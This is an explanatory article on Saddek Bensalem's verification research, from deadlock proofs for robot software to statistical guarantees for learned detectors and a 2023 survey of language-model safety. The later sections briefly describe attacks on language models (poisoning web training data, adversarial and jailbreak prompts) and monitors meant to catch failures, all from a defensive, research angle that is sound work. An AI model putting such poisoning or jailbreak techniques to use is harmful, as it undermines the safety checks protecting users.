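# Saddek Bensalem on verifying and validating systems that use machine learning

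## Bensalem's career and the verification of robot software, 1990–2020

Saddek Bensalem is a computer scientist in Grenoble, France, who works on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof or exhaustive analysis to check that a system meets a precise specification. For three decades Bensalem worked on conventional programs, many of them in robots and embedded devices. In 2020 Bensalem turned to systems with learned components. These components, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians, get their behaviour from training data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The work bears on AI safety because cars and robots that can hurt people now contain learned components, and the methods engineers use to gain confidence in ordinary critical software do not directly apply to them.

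Bensalem's home page lists infinite-state systems as the research theme from 1990 to 2003. The variables in these systems can take unboundedly many values, so no tool can list every state. The next themes were the verification and testing of real-time systems and, from 2007, the design of systems that are correct by construction. Engineers build such systems in steps that each preserve proven properties, so they need not verify the finished system from scratch. Bensalem led the "Rigorous System Design" team at Verimag, a laboratory in Grenoble, from 2008 to 2020, and made research visits to SRI, Stanford and two NASA centres, among others. Verimag's *Best scientific publication prize for Saddek Bensalem* records an award from the French aerospace research foundation, which also funded part of the robot work described below. The home page lists a professorship at Université Grenoble Alpes,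 while papers from 2025 give Bensalem's affiliation as CSX-AI, Grenoble. Almost all of the research was done with collaborators.

Engineers usually refer to verification and validation together as V&V. Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks that it meets its users' needs. A rover that obeys a badly chosen speed limit passes verification but fails validation. Roboticists usually rely on simulation and testing for both. In *Toward a More Dependable Software Architecture for Autonomous Robots* (2009), Bensalem, Gallien and colleagues explained that these methods fall short because each run covers a single set of operating conditions and inputs, a tiny fraction of what a complex robot may meet. They listed questions that no one could answer with the robot architectures of the time, including whether a service robot could be guaranteed not to open its gripper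 while holding a cup of coffee. They also acknowledged that formal verification had not become standard engineering practice after decades of research. Model checkers, which explore a system's states exhaustively, could not handle large state spaces, and theorem provers required too much human effort for too little perceived gain.

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a system while it operates and raises an alarm when the system violates a condition or an input looks unsafe. It checks only the run that happens, so it scales well but provides no guarantees in advance.

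### BIP: components, connectors, priorities

The robot work is based on BIP, a modelling language and set of tools that Basu, Bozga and Sifakis described in 2006. The name stands for Behaviour, Interaction, Priority, and a BIP model has a layer for each.

At the lowest level, every component is an automaton with locations, variables, and transitions between the locations. Each transition has a port (a name through which other components can synchronise with it), a guard (a condition on the variables) and a function that updates the variables. A component can make a transition only when the guard holds and the rest of the system allows an interaction on that port.

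Connectors form the middle layer and determine which ports may act together. In a rendezvous, all the connected components move at once or none does. In a broadcast, one component starts the interaction and any others that are ready join in. Connectors store no state, which keeps coordination separate from the components' behaviour.

Often several interactions are possible at once, and the priority layer chooses among them. On the rover described below, for example, a transition that aborts a service has priority over every other transition of its controller, so the robot does not begin another step of a cancelled task.

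A program called the BIP engine executes the model. In each cycle it works out which interactions the current state allows, discards those with low priority, picks one of the rest and triggers the components involved. Engineers can therefore run the robot with the same model they analysed offline.

### Ruling out deadlock with D-Finder

A deadlock is a system state in which no interaction is possible. Searching every global state for deadlocks is difficult because the number of states multiplies with each added component. Ten components with ten locations each already give ten billion combinations. In *D-Finder*, Bensalem, Bozga and colleagues presented a tool that avoids this enumeration by using invariants, which are conditions that hold in every state a system can reach.

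D-Finder first computes an invariant Φᵢ for each component separately. It then computes an interaction invariant Ψ, which captures the constraints that the connectors impose on the components jointly. To find Ψ, the tool searches for sets of locations such that any interaction that moves a component out of the set also moves some component into it. If a component starts in such a set, at least one component will always be in it. If (Φ₁ ∧ … ∧ Φₙ) ∧ Ψ implies a property, the whole system has that property. To check for deadlock, D-Finder defines DIS as the condition that no interaction is possible, and passes the conjunction of all the Φᵢ, Ψ and DIS to a solver. If no state satisfies the conjunction, the system cannot deadlock.

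Suppose two modules on a robot, A and B, both need the camera and the arm. Each module can hold neither device, one or both, and each device can be free or busy, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. A module takes a device through a rendezvous with it, which is possible only while the device is free, and releases its devices only once it has both. A needs to take the camera first, and B needs to take the arm first. If A gets the camera and B gets the arm, each waits for the device the other holds. Neither can release its device, so the robot is stuck.

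The invariants correctly allow this state. For the arm, the interaction invariant is "the arm is free, or A holds both devices, or B holds the arm", and in the deadlock B holds the arm. The solver finds a state that satisfies every condition, and the tool reports it.

Now make both modules take the camera first. No module can hold the arm alone any more, so the invariant tightens to "the arm is free, or A holds both devices, or B holds both". The one for the camera is "the camera is free, or at least one module holds something". Consider what can happen:

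- If a module holds both devices, it can release them.
- If a module holds only the camera and neither module holds both devices, the arm is free and the module can take it.
- If neither module holds anything, the camera is free and either module can take it.

Other invariants of the same kind rule out inconsistent combinations, such as a module holding a device that counts as free. Some interaction is then possible in every state that the invariants allow, which proves that the system never deadlocks. It does not prove that the modules share fairly, since A could take the camera repeatedly while B waits.

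The invariants hold in every reachable state, so the method does not miss a deadlock, but they usually also hold in some unreachable states, so a deadlock that the solver finds may be spurious. D-Finder can then compute stronger invariants or search the state space around the suspected deadlock. If neither settles the matter, the user gets no verdict.

D-Finder achieved a large gain in scale on the dining philosophers problem, the classic form of the camera-and-arm puzzle, in which diners in a ring each need two shared forks. On one desktop machine, the model checker Spin ran out of memory at 17 philosophers and NuSMV at 150, while D-Finder handled about 3,000. That run took nearly 55 minutes and left one candidate deadlock for closer analysis. The benchmark is an easy one, though, because it consists of thousands of copies of the same tiny component. In the fuller account of the method,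 *Compositional Verification for Component-based Systems and Application*, Bensalem, Bozga and colleagues (2010) also excluded interactions that pass data between components, which they called "a severe limitation in practice". They left out priorities too, but this matters little for deadlock, since a priority rule discards an interaction only when a preferred one is available.

### The Dala rover

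Bensalem's group took on the harder test of real robot software with LAAS, a laboratory in Toulouse. LAAS's tool GenoM builds a robot's functional level, the bottom layer of software, which handles image processing, obstacle avoidance and motion control. A decisional level above it plans and issues requests. The two groups translated GenoM modules into BIP and ran the result on Dala, a wheeled rover.

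The 2009 work covered the four modules that take Dala from laser scan to wheel speed. Bensalem and colleagues checked the model for three kinds of fault. The first was actions in the wrong order, and a model checker confirmed that the navigation module never starts driving towards a target before the speed has been set successfully. The second was faulty synchronisation. D-Finder reported several potential deadlocks, but a search of a simplified model showed that none of them could occur. The third was stale data, since a robot that steers by an old obstacle map may hit something. To detect this, they added an observer, a component that enters an error state if the navigation module reads a map older than a set limit, 20 milliseconds in their example.

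In *A Verifiable and Correct-by-Construction Controller for Robot Functional Levels*, Bensalem, de Silva and colleagues (2013) automated the translation and extended it to nearly all of Dala's modules, in a scenario modelled on Mars exploration. They wrote the safety rules as connectors. One rejects a request to move while the high-resolution camera is taking a picture, another stops the rover before it communicates with an orbiter, and another blocks any new device that would overload the battery. The engine enforces these rules during operation, so they hold even if the planning software above it contains bugs.

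Each such rule also removes possible interactions, and removing too many produces a deadlock. D-Finder found one caused by a rule that forbade the navigation module to read obstacle data once the data's age reached five units. The navigation module then stalled, which stopped the clock it shared with the other modules, so the mapping module that should have supplied fresh data stopped as well. Bensalem and his colleagues tried a repair that aborted the drive whenever the data was stale, but D-Finder found almost the same deadlock, this time with the drive already aborting. Their second repair aborts the drive only if it is executing. Another deadlock came from a circle of four components inside the navigation module, two of them timers, each waiting for the next. The team writes that the design had "seemed correct", and it is hard to see how a tester would have reached that combination of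 timer values and half-finished services.

D-Finder took between 14 seconds and just under 14 minutes to check each of thirteen modules. An improved version confirmed in about five minutes that a group of five modules, with 171 components and 2.9 × 10⁹⁰ states, synchronised without deadlock.

Running the robot through the BIP engine used about ten times as much processor time as GenoM alone, even with safety rules left out of the model to keep the comparison fair. But a mission of four and a half minutes took only about four seconds longer. The authors think this is most likely because the processors had spare capacity, since average usage was 6.3% with GenoM alone and 52% with BIP. They add that the time the rover needs for physical actions, such as driving and turning its camera mount, may also have hidden some of the extra computation. In further runs they injected faults, and the engine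 blocked the unsafe actions and reported them to the planner.

The guarantee covers only the coordination of the modules. The proof excludes planning and the C and C++ routines that the modules call to process images and calculate paths. *Rigorous design of robot software*, from the same effort to join GenoM and BIP, is also confined to the functional level and does not cover planning.

### Checking time while the robot runs

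This model handled time poorly, since it counted ticks and relied on a system call to pace them. In *Compositional Verification for Timed Systems Based on Automatic Invariant Generation* (2015), Ben Rayana, Bensalem and colleagues extended the invariant method to components with real clocks. Their tool, RTD-Finder, adds "history clocks" to each component and derives constraints that relate those clocks across components.

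In *Runtime Verification of Timed Properties in Autonomous Robots* (2020), Foughali, Bensalem, Combaz and Ingrand automatically translated GenoM modules into the real-time version of BIP. The resulting timed models of a whole robot were still too large for model checking, so the researchers had the BIP engine check timed properties and react to violations while it ran a real Robotnik robot.

LAAS's *Presentation of the BIP Engine experiment* documents a test of this kind from September 2019, on a robot named Minnie. Ingrand (2019) put Minnie's software at nine components and about 200,000 lines of code, including libraries. The monitor was a small automaton with a clock that restarted whenever the laser scanner published a scan. If more than two seconds passed without a new scan, it triggered an emergency stop. When the team deliberately delayed the scanner, the monitor tripped as the two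 seconds ran out, and the stopping routine began 5 milliseconds later. At the logged speed of 0.36 metres per second, the robot would have travelled about 70 centimetres without new laser data before the alarm. The log also contains repeated engine warnings, from before the injected fault, that other components had missed their timing constraints, but the monitor checked only the laser scanner.

### Rigorous system design and its limit

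These projects reflect a general position about engineering that Sifakis (2012) set out in *Rigorous System Design*. He described a model-based process that leads from requirements to a correct implementation. The process relies on separation of concerns, construction from components, consistent semantics across all steps, and correctness by construction. Bensalem's team took its name and agenda from this programme. Verimag's *RSD (Archive)* describes the aim as a "coherent and accountable process" for building systems of guaranteed quality at reasonable cost. Tools handle the tedious and error-prone steps, and the method identifies the points where a person has to decide. The process is accountable in the sense that an engineer can trace each property of the finished system to the step that secured it.

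All of this work assumes that components have specifications. In the camera-and-arm example, the proof starts from automata that somebody wrote, and their invariants follow from the text of the model. A pedestrian detector has no such text, because nobody can write down, in terms of pixel values, the condition that separates images with a pedestrian from images without one. That is the main reason to train a network. BIP could still enclose a trained network, as it enclosed Dala's C++ routines, and guarantee that the network runs at the right moment on fresh images. But the proof would not cover whether the network's answer is right, just as it did not cover whether the rover's image processing was right.

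In October 2020 Bensalem started a project on "Engineering Trustworthy Learning-enabled Systems", alongside the European project FOCETA, to combine model-based design with components built from data. Its aims include adapting the verification techniques of model-driven design to learned components and avoiding the need to repeat all verification and validation each time a learning-enabled system changes.

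## The FOCETA project and provable guarantees, 2020–2023

FOCETA (Foundations for Continuous Engineering of Trustworthy Autonomy) was a European research project that Bensalem coordinated. It ran from October 2020 to September 2023, according to *FOCETA*, a page by the partner institute fortiss. The partners included universities in Grenoble, Liverpool, Graz and Thessaloniki, and the companies DENSO, Siemens and Intel.

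FOCETA addressed a practical problem with learned components, which engineers keep changing. A car maker that collects new road data retrains its pedestrian detector, and the new network may behave differently on any image, including those the old one handled well. Under ordinary safety practice, the maker would then have to verify and validate the car again. FOCETA aimed to make verification and validation incremental and to join "data-driven" with "model-based" engineering, according to CORDIS's *Continuous engineering for new-era, complex smart robotics*, the project's entry in the EU's research database. Verimag's *Foundations for Engineering Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* explains that the two are combined because data-based techniques offer performance and model-based techniques offer guarantees.

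The partners planned to connect the components through contracts. A contract states what a component may assume about its inputs and what it must then deliver. If a new version of a component satisfies the old contract, the components around it need no new proof. Engineers can often check this for a path planner, but it is hard to show for any version of a pedestrian detector, and the rest of the project's work largely follows from that difficulty.

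### Two design flows and a loop

CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* describes two design flows, one for building a learned component and one for integrating it with conventional components. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) go through the steps in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*.

Engineers building a learned component prepare data, train a network and then look for its faults in two ways. They use falsification to search for inputs on which the network decides wrongly, and explanation methods to look for decisions that do not fit human perception, such as recognising a "pedestrian" by the pavement. They attempt formal verification only when neither search finds an error. They use each failure they find to add training data or change the training. Once the network is in use, they analyse recorded data to estimate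 how likely it is to run without failure over the next hour, for example.

To integrate the component, engineers first simulate the whole system, which lets them stage crashes and rare weather without endangering anyone. Bensalem and colleagues warn that a photo-realistic image is not necessarily a realistic one, so someone still has to show that results from the simulator carry over to the road. During operation, runtime monitors watch both the network and the system around it. If a monitor reports a misclassification that does not affect the control decision, the system can ignore it. If the problem is serious, the system can switch to a simpler controller. Engineers can also take the recorded situation back to the design stage.

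### Automated valet parking

*Continuous Engineering for Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Bensalem, Katsaros and colleagues, describes how the project team applied this method to three automotive and medical systems. CORDIS lists two industrial use cases, automated valet parking and a controller for a pump that infuses anaesthetic drugs. The controller has to keep a patient at the required depth of sedation, and the partners tested it on a laboratory bench.

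*Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) describes the parking system that Esen and Liao developed at the car supplier DENSO. The driver leaves the car at a drop-off zone and the car drives itself to a free bay. Car parks suit a first attempt at full automation because a slow car can reach a safe state by stopping. The DENSO car drives at no more than 2.8 metres per second and must be able to brake at 7 metres per second squared, so it needs less than 60 centimetres to stop once the brakes are fully on. The safety goal is that the car never hits a pedestrian while it is moving. In the main scenario, two pedestrians walk out from the parking bays, and the nearer one may hide the other, who then steps in front of the car.

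Esen and Liao cite an estimate that a highly automated car would have to drive at least 6.62 billion kilometres to demonstrate its safety, which makes road testing impractical. The partners instead searched for failures in simulation with OpenSBT, a tool from fortiss. It scores each simulated run, for example by how close the car came to another road user, and uses the scores to generate more dangerous scenarios.

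The DENSO team also changed the detector's training objective. Training usually rewards a predicted box for matching the true outline of an object. For avoiding collisions, however, a box that is slightly too large causes at most an unnecessary stop, while one that cuts off part of a pedestrian could lead to an injury. The team therefore based the objective on how much of the true box the prediction covers, together with a ratio of distances. The resulting detector made about as many accurate predictions as one trained with a standard objective, and it avoided many of the unsafe ones. The training and test images came from a simulator, so the comparison does not show how either detector would perform in a real car park.

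While the car drives, a runtime monitor called FuzzOD compares the detector's output with a separate estimate of depth and motion in the scene, and converts any inconsistency into a risk level. When the team placed an unknown object such as an animal in the car park, the detector usually failed to recognise it, because the training data contained no such objects. FuzzOD raised the risk level, and a safety shield, which overrides unsafe commands, stopped the car. Esen and Liao describe adding animals to the training data and retraining the detector as the next step in the loop, not as an experiment they had run.

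Retraining again raises the question of how much to reverify. Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, addressed it using the system's assurance case, a structured argument for safety with evidence behind each claim. They wrote the argument as logical rules under which the car is safe if its requirements are valid, each component is safe and the whole system passes its own checks. Their software tracks which claims depend on which inputs and renews only the claims that a change affects. Under these rules, retraining the detector leaves the evidence for the planner and the controller intact, but the tests of the whole car have to run again. Changing a requirement affects much more of the argument, because the claims about all three components depend on specifications derived from the requirements.

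Sorokin and colleagues call their experience preliminary and did not try to build a complete assurance case. CORDIS reports that FOCETA "significantly reduces" design and verification time, but gives no measurements.

### Writing down what the system should do

Tests and monitors both need a definition of failure. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, proposed a logical language that ignores the inside of the network and refers only to the objects it reports. One requirement for the parking system reads:

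∀y ∈ Obj ((pedestrian(y) ∧ range(y)) → detect(y))

One formula requires that, for every pedestrian within a set range, the detector report a pedestrian at almost the same position. Other formulas refer to earlier moments, for example to require that the detector miss an object in at most one of X frames. The language covers only safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, because a monitor can detect their violation within finite time. Engineers can turn "the car eventually reaches its bay" into a safety property by adding a deadline.

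Formal notation also brings out differences that are easy to miss in prose. In English, one of the paper's traffic rules states that a moving car must not have sensed a red light within the last second. The accompanying formula instead forbids the car from moving continuously for more than a second after sensing the light, so only the formula allows time to brake.

The language does not solve the problem of defining a pedestrian. The term pedestrian(y) refers to whether y really is a pedestrian, which is known in a simulation but not on the road. In their 2023 paper, Bensalem and colleagues also note that the language does not cover some ways the detector can fail, such as sensitivity to small disturbances and deliberately planted faults. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still treats specification as a bottleneck, with safety requirements scattered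 across regulations, incident reports and unstated expectations.

### An error rate in place of a proof

If nobody can fully specify a detector's task, engineers can at least ask how often it will be wrong in use. The 2023 paper defines the generalisation error of a network N as

G = Σₓ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] × Oₚ(x)

Here f(x) is the correct answer for input x, and the bracketed term is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. Oₚ is the operational profile, the probability of each input in actual use. Suppose a detector is wrong on 0.5% of daytime images and 2% of images taken at dusk. If a tenth of its use is at dusk, its error is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.65%. If that share rises to half, the error rises to 1.25%, although the network is the same.

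Bensalem and colleagues divide this error into three parts. For example, the best network with the same architecture might be wrong 0.4% of the time, and the best possible classifier 0.1%.

- The estimation error is the gap between the trained network and the best one with its architecture, here 0.25%. Better training reduces it.
- The approximation error is the gap between that best network and the best conceivable classifier, here 0.3%. A better architecture reduces it.
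- The Bayes error is the remaining 0.1%. It arises where the correct answer is itself uncertain, as when two people label the same image differently. Training cannot remove it, though better data collection can reduce it.

Nobody knows the best possible network for a real task, so engineers cannot measure the parts separately. The division is mainly useful for identifying which stage of development can reduce which kind of error.

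The authors argue that the methods available in 2023 could not guarantee a low value of G. Exact verifiers turn a network into constraints for a solver, and they work only on small networks. Approximate verifiers reached about 10,000 hidden neurons, according to the authors, but modern networks have millions. Testing is feasible on large networks, but its measures of thoroughness come from conventional software, where a tester can count how many statements have run. Neurons lack the clear meaning of program variables, and exercising more of them correlates only weakly with finding more faults. The authors add that conventional critical software may be free of faults, but failures in neural networks are so easy to find that a perfect network seems unlikely.

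They propose a verification method in two steps. The first is to analyse and test the system as a whole, to find risks that arise from the interaction of its parts. The second is to analyse the learned components in detail. Statistical guarantees are meant to connect the two, in the form

P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

which means that, with confidence above 1 − δ, the error rate is at most ε. A requirement on the car would contain terms for its detector, each with its own ε and δ, and engineers would work out what these imply for the car. If the detector fails independently of the other components, its average error rate is enough. If failures tend to coincide, the calculation needs a figure for the particular input. A dark garage, for example, could mislead both the detector and the depth estimate that FuzzOD relies on.

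### The two bounds on a monitored network

The guarantee covers a network combined with a runtime monitor, because the network is not expected to be safe on its own. The monitor groups the network's past decisions by similarity and encloses each group in a box. It accepts a new decision that falls in a box of good past behaviour and rejects one that falls in a box of bad behaviour. A monitor that rejected everything would be safe but useless, so both safety and usefulness matter.

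The first is the error rate within a box, or how often the box's verdict is wrong for inputs that land in it. The aim is to bound this rate for each box. The second is coverage, the chance that a future input falls in any of the boxes. The monitor cannot judge an input outside every box because there are no similar past cases to support a verdict.

For the error within a box, the authors suggest Hoeffding's inequality, among other methods. With n independent samples, it gives

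true error ≤ observed error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

with confidence 1 − δ. Suppose a box receives 1,000 samples and 10 of the verdicts are wrong. At 95% confidence δ is 0.05, so the added margin is √(2.996 / 2,000), or about 3.9%. The bound is 1% + 3.9% = 4.9%.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any bounded quantity, which makes it loose for rare failures. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes does better:

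| Observed at 95% confidence | Hoeffding bound | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 errors in 1,000 samples | 4.9% | 1.7% |
| No errors in 1,000 samples | 3.9% | 0.3% |
| No errors in 3 million samples | 0.07% | 0.0001% |

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million independent tests without a failure. A system with true error rate p passes n such tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3 million tests when p is one in a million. A single failure raises the number of tests required. Using Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.5 trillion samples for the same claim.

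All of these figures depend on how engineers collect the samples. Hoeffding's inequality in its basic form requires independent samples, but consecutive frames from a car's camera are nearly identical. A thousand of them may show one pedestrian crossing one lane, which is closer to a single sample. CORDIS's *Foundations for Continuous Engineering of Trustworthy Autonomy* lists a 2023 paper by Salako and Zhao on why Bayesian reliability assessments need not assume independent tests.

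The samples must also follow the operational profile. Three million images from a simulator support a claim only about the simulator, and recordings made in summer may reveal little about winter. Attackers don't choose inputs according to the profile, so a network with a tiny average error can still fail on every image they construct to fool it.

The samples used to estimate a box's error rate must also be separate from those used to draw the box. If engineers draw a box around decisions because they were correct, the error rate on those decisions will always be zero. Bensalem and colleagues suggest using "the known points that fall within the box", which is sound only if those points come from a separate set. FOCETA's loop makes this requirement harder to meet because engineers feed failures back into training. Those cases can no longer serve as independent tests, and the bound for the old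 network does not apply to the retrained one.

The paper leaves combining the two bounds to future work, but a crude combination is simple. Suppose there are 50 boxes, each with 1,000 fresh samples and 1% observed error. For all 50 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs a δ of 0.001, which raises the bound per box to 6.9%. If a separate test shows, also with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of inputs fall outside the boxes, the total error is at most 11.9%, with at least 90% confidence. This counts every input outside the boxes as an error, though the car could stop for those. Even so, the bound from these 50,000 samples is far too high for a pedestrian detector. A useful guarantee would need a much tighter combination or far more data, as well as a way to derive the risk of a collision over a whole drive from errors on single images.

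### Binary and probabilistic views of safety

Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is weaker than a proof that failures cannot occur. They defend it by contrasting two views of safety. On the "binary" view, engineers should establish a definite boundary within which the system is safe, and can then operate it there with confidence. On the "probabilistic" view, which they favour, the boundary of a complex system with learned parts is too blurred to establish definitely, and engineers should measure safety by the observed frequency of failures.

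In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (2022), Sifakis and Harel advocate a similar "hybrid design", which combines learned and model-based parts and seeks a compromise between performance and trustworthiness. They consider simulation and testing the only realistic approach for the whole system, while Bensalem and colleagues hope to extend statistical guarantees from the components to the whole system.

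The case against the binary view rested partly on the size of networks, which is now a weaker objection. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, ran a widely used verification method, DeepPoly, on image networks with 2.94 million and 13.6 million neurons. In their comparison, the largest network that any earlier DeepPoly tool finished analyzing had about 968,000 neurons. The method computes limits on what a network can output for a whole region of inputs. These limits may be too loose to prove the desired property even when the analysis finishes, but their tool also proved 68 properties on which an older tool ran out of time.

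A typical property of this kind is that every image within a small distance of a given image receives the same label. Unlike an average error rate, this property helps against an attacker who alters a few pixels. But it does not establish that the label is correct, and it does not cover a pedestrian in a pose unlike any in the images checked. Faster verifiers cannot solve these problems, which result from the missing specification.

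The binary view is more promising where engineers can write down the requirement. The parking system's second learned component steers the car along its planned path and must keep it within a set distance of that path. Engineers can state this requirement without defining a pedestrian, but to prove that the component meets it, they would also need a reliable model of how the car moves.

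## The 2023 survey of large language model safety

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are far larger than a pedestrian detector and accept almost any text as input. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models*, Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) examined whether engineers can extend verification and validation to these models. Most of the 17 authors worked at the University of Liverpool, while Bensalem and Changshun Wu contributed from Grenoble. The FOCETA grant paid for some of the work. The survey cites more than 370 works. It first appeared in May 2023 and was published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence Review* in 2024.

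### Three classes of problem

The authors sort the known problems into inherent issues, attacks and unintended bugs.

Inherent issues, such as factual and reasoning errors, are weaknesses that developers cannot readily remove, although more data and better training may gradually reduce them. In August 2023 the authors told five chatbots that Adam's wife is Eve and Adam's daughter is Alice, and asked who Alice is to Eve. Four said Alice was Eve's granddaughter, and only GPT-4 answered "daughter".

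Attacks are deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, and some begin before the model is trained. For example, an attacker can plant corrupted text on websites from which developers collect training data. The survey cites a study of a much simpler system, a spam filter, in which tampering with 1% of the training data could make the filter useless.

Unintended bugs are developers' mistakes. In 2023 a fault in an open-source library let ChatGPT users see other people's chat histories, and it may have exposed payment information for 1.2% of paying subscribers. The fault was in conventional software, so it required no new kind of verification. The authors also class bias as an unintended bug, reasoning that better training data could remove it. This somewhat blurs the boundary with inherent issues, since developers hope to reduce those with better data too.

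### Searching for failures before attempting a proof

The authors propose much the same order of work as FOCETA: search for failures and explain them, attempt resource-intensive formal verification only on a model that passes, and monitor it in operation. For language models, the search also relies on red teams, whose members try to make the model misbehave. Regulation and ethical principles apply at every stage.

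Red teams depend on scarce human ingenuity, so the authors want to automate more of the search. They describe automated testing in terms of an oracle, a coverage measure and a test generator. For a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, these might work as follows:

- The oracle decides whether an answer is correct, for instance by comparing it with a pharmacist's answer.
- The coverage measure gives the share of relevant cases that the tests include, such as combinations of a medicine and a patient group.
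- The generator writes the test questions.

Verification then amounts to asking whether the share of tests that the chatbot passes is above a set threshold.

All three parts are hard to build for a language model. The oracle needs a definition of "close enough to the pharmacist's answer", and that definition would be the specification that is missing. Coverage and generation are difficult because texts have no natural order. A tester can make an image slightly darker, but nobody has defined the smallest step from one question to the next. The model may also answer the same question differently each time. If it gets a question wrong on 5% of attempts, it has a 36% chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row.

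### Proving that a label cannot change

Most of the verification methods in the survey address robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. One is interval bound propagation, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a network labels a film review positive when the score 2x − y is above zero, and that swapping words for synonyms can move x anywhere between 1 and 2 and y anywhere between 0 and 1. Then 2x lies between 2 and 4, and −y lies between −1 and 0, so the score stays between 1 and 4. Since this range is above zero, no combination of these synonyms can change the label.

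In a real network, the method repeats this calculation layer by layer. One pass covers every combination of word choices, which is useful because a 20-word sentence with five options for each word has about 95 trillion versions, far too many to test one at a time.

Interval analysis is imprecise because it ignores how quantities depend on each other. If x lies between 1 and 2, the interval for x − x runs from −1 to 1, although x − x is always 0. Such errors build up from layer to layer until the final range includes both positive and negative values and can't be used to prove anything. Abstract interpretation, a broader family of methods that the survey also covers, can use shapes that keep track of some of these relationships, but this takes more computation.

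Randomised smoothing takes a statistical approach. The program adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning label has probability p above one half, no change to the input smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the outcome, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. In practice the program estimates p from samples, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. It applies to the vote, not to a single run of the network. The method needs no access to the network's weights, but it multiplies the cost of every answer.

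Smoothing suits images better than text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that Gaussian noise is not well defined for tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary. Some researchers therefore hide random words instead of adding noise. According to *CluCERT* (2025), this damages grammar and meaning, and the resulting certificates do not help against an attacker who rewords a text without changing its meaning.

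Bensalem and Wu later addressed another obstacle, that a language model produces a reply rather than a label. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) add a classifier that sorts each final reply into a category, such as harmful or harmless, or one of a service robot's commands, so that the vote is over categories. The certificate requires a bound on this classifier's error rate. The team also found that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples can suffice with little loss, which matters when each sample is a run of a large model.

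### Why language models defeat most of these methods

Researchers developed these methods mainly for small classifiers. Huang and colleagues note that language models commonly have more than 10 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and consider layer-by-layer methods computationally impractical at that scale. Interval calculations also need a model's weights, and OpenAI had stopped publishing those of its main models. Finally, a proof that a label cannot change assumes that the network gives one answer to each input, but a language model can give many answers to the same input.

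The authors therefore recommended black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. These work even when the weights are closed, but they cannot provide the kind of proof that D-Finder gave for the rover. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that, in the worst case, a black-box verifier may have to query the model on every possible input. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens. A proof about all of them would have to use some structure in the inputs or the model. Without that, black-box testing can support only statistical claims.

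The authors also suggested working towards smaller models, for example by training a small "student" to imitate a large "teacher". But a proof about the student does not apply to the teacher, so this helps only if the student is the model people use.

### Monitors, rules and training

Huang and colleagues also consider it "very difficult, if not impossible" in the foreseeable future to train a model so well that it needs no separate monitor. A training set contains only partial information, and they see no evidence that current methods can infer the rest. Training also does not establish the limits within which a model generalises correctly, so the model cannot reliably identify inputs outside those limits.

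This is a good argument for an independent check, but it also counts against many of the checks available, because a monitor that learns from examples has incomplete data too. The authors acknowledge a related problem with monitors that rely on a model's uncertainty, which is that a confident answer can still be wrong. For some tasks they suggest established tools without this weakness, such as program verifiers for generated code and theorem provers for mathematics.

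Bensalem and his co-authors consider technical methods necessary but possibly not enough, because it may be impossible to build a language model that nobody can abuse. They therefore also call for ethical principles, regulation, and industrial standards that engineers can follow to comply with the rules. For example, a law may require robustness without specifying a workable way to demonstrate it.

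The survey also recommends that universities change what they teach. Verification and validation of AI models are not central to computer science courses, and companies often ask engineers with no safety training to build models for critical uses. The survey proposes a reference curriculum with an optional programme on safe AI, and courses that include formal verification and statistics. It also describes a divided research community, in which AI researchers and specialists in rigorous design attend separate conferences and mean different things by "trustworthiness".

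### What engineers can certify in 2026

In 2023 Bensalem and his coauthors found "a conspicuous absence of research" on verifying large language models. Researchers have since produced guarantees for models with tens of billions of parameters, though these guarantees cover narrow claims.

Because a model's replies can vary, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, prove bounds on the probability that its reply to a given prompt satisfies an oracle, such as a classifier that detects toxic text. Their program builds a tree of possible replies, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and separately adds up the probabilities of the finished replies that pass and those that fail. Suppose the passing replies found so far have a total probability of 0.70 and the failing ones 0.12. The remaining 0.18 is unresolved, so the true probability of an acceptable reply lies between 0.70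 and 0.88. If the required level is 0.9, the program can already certify the prompt as risky.

The team tested the program on five models with published weights, ranging from 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. It took about two minutes per prompt on the two longer tasks. Of 300 adversarial prompts designed to elicit toxic text, it certified 142 as safe and 54 as risky for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, and 1 as safe and 279 as risky for the largest, Llama-3.3-70B. It found up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a verifier that sampled replies at random.

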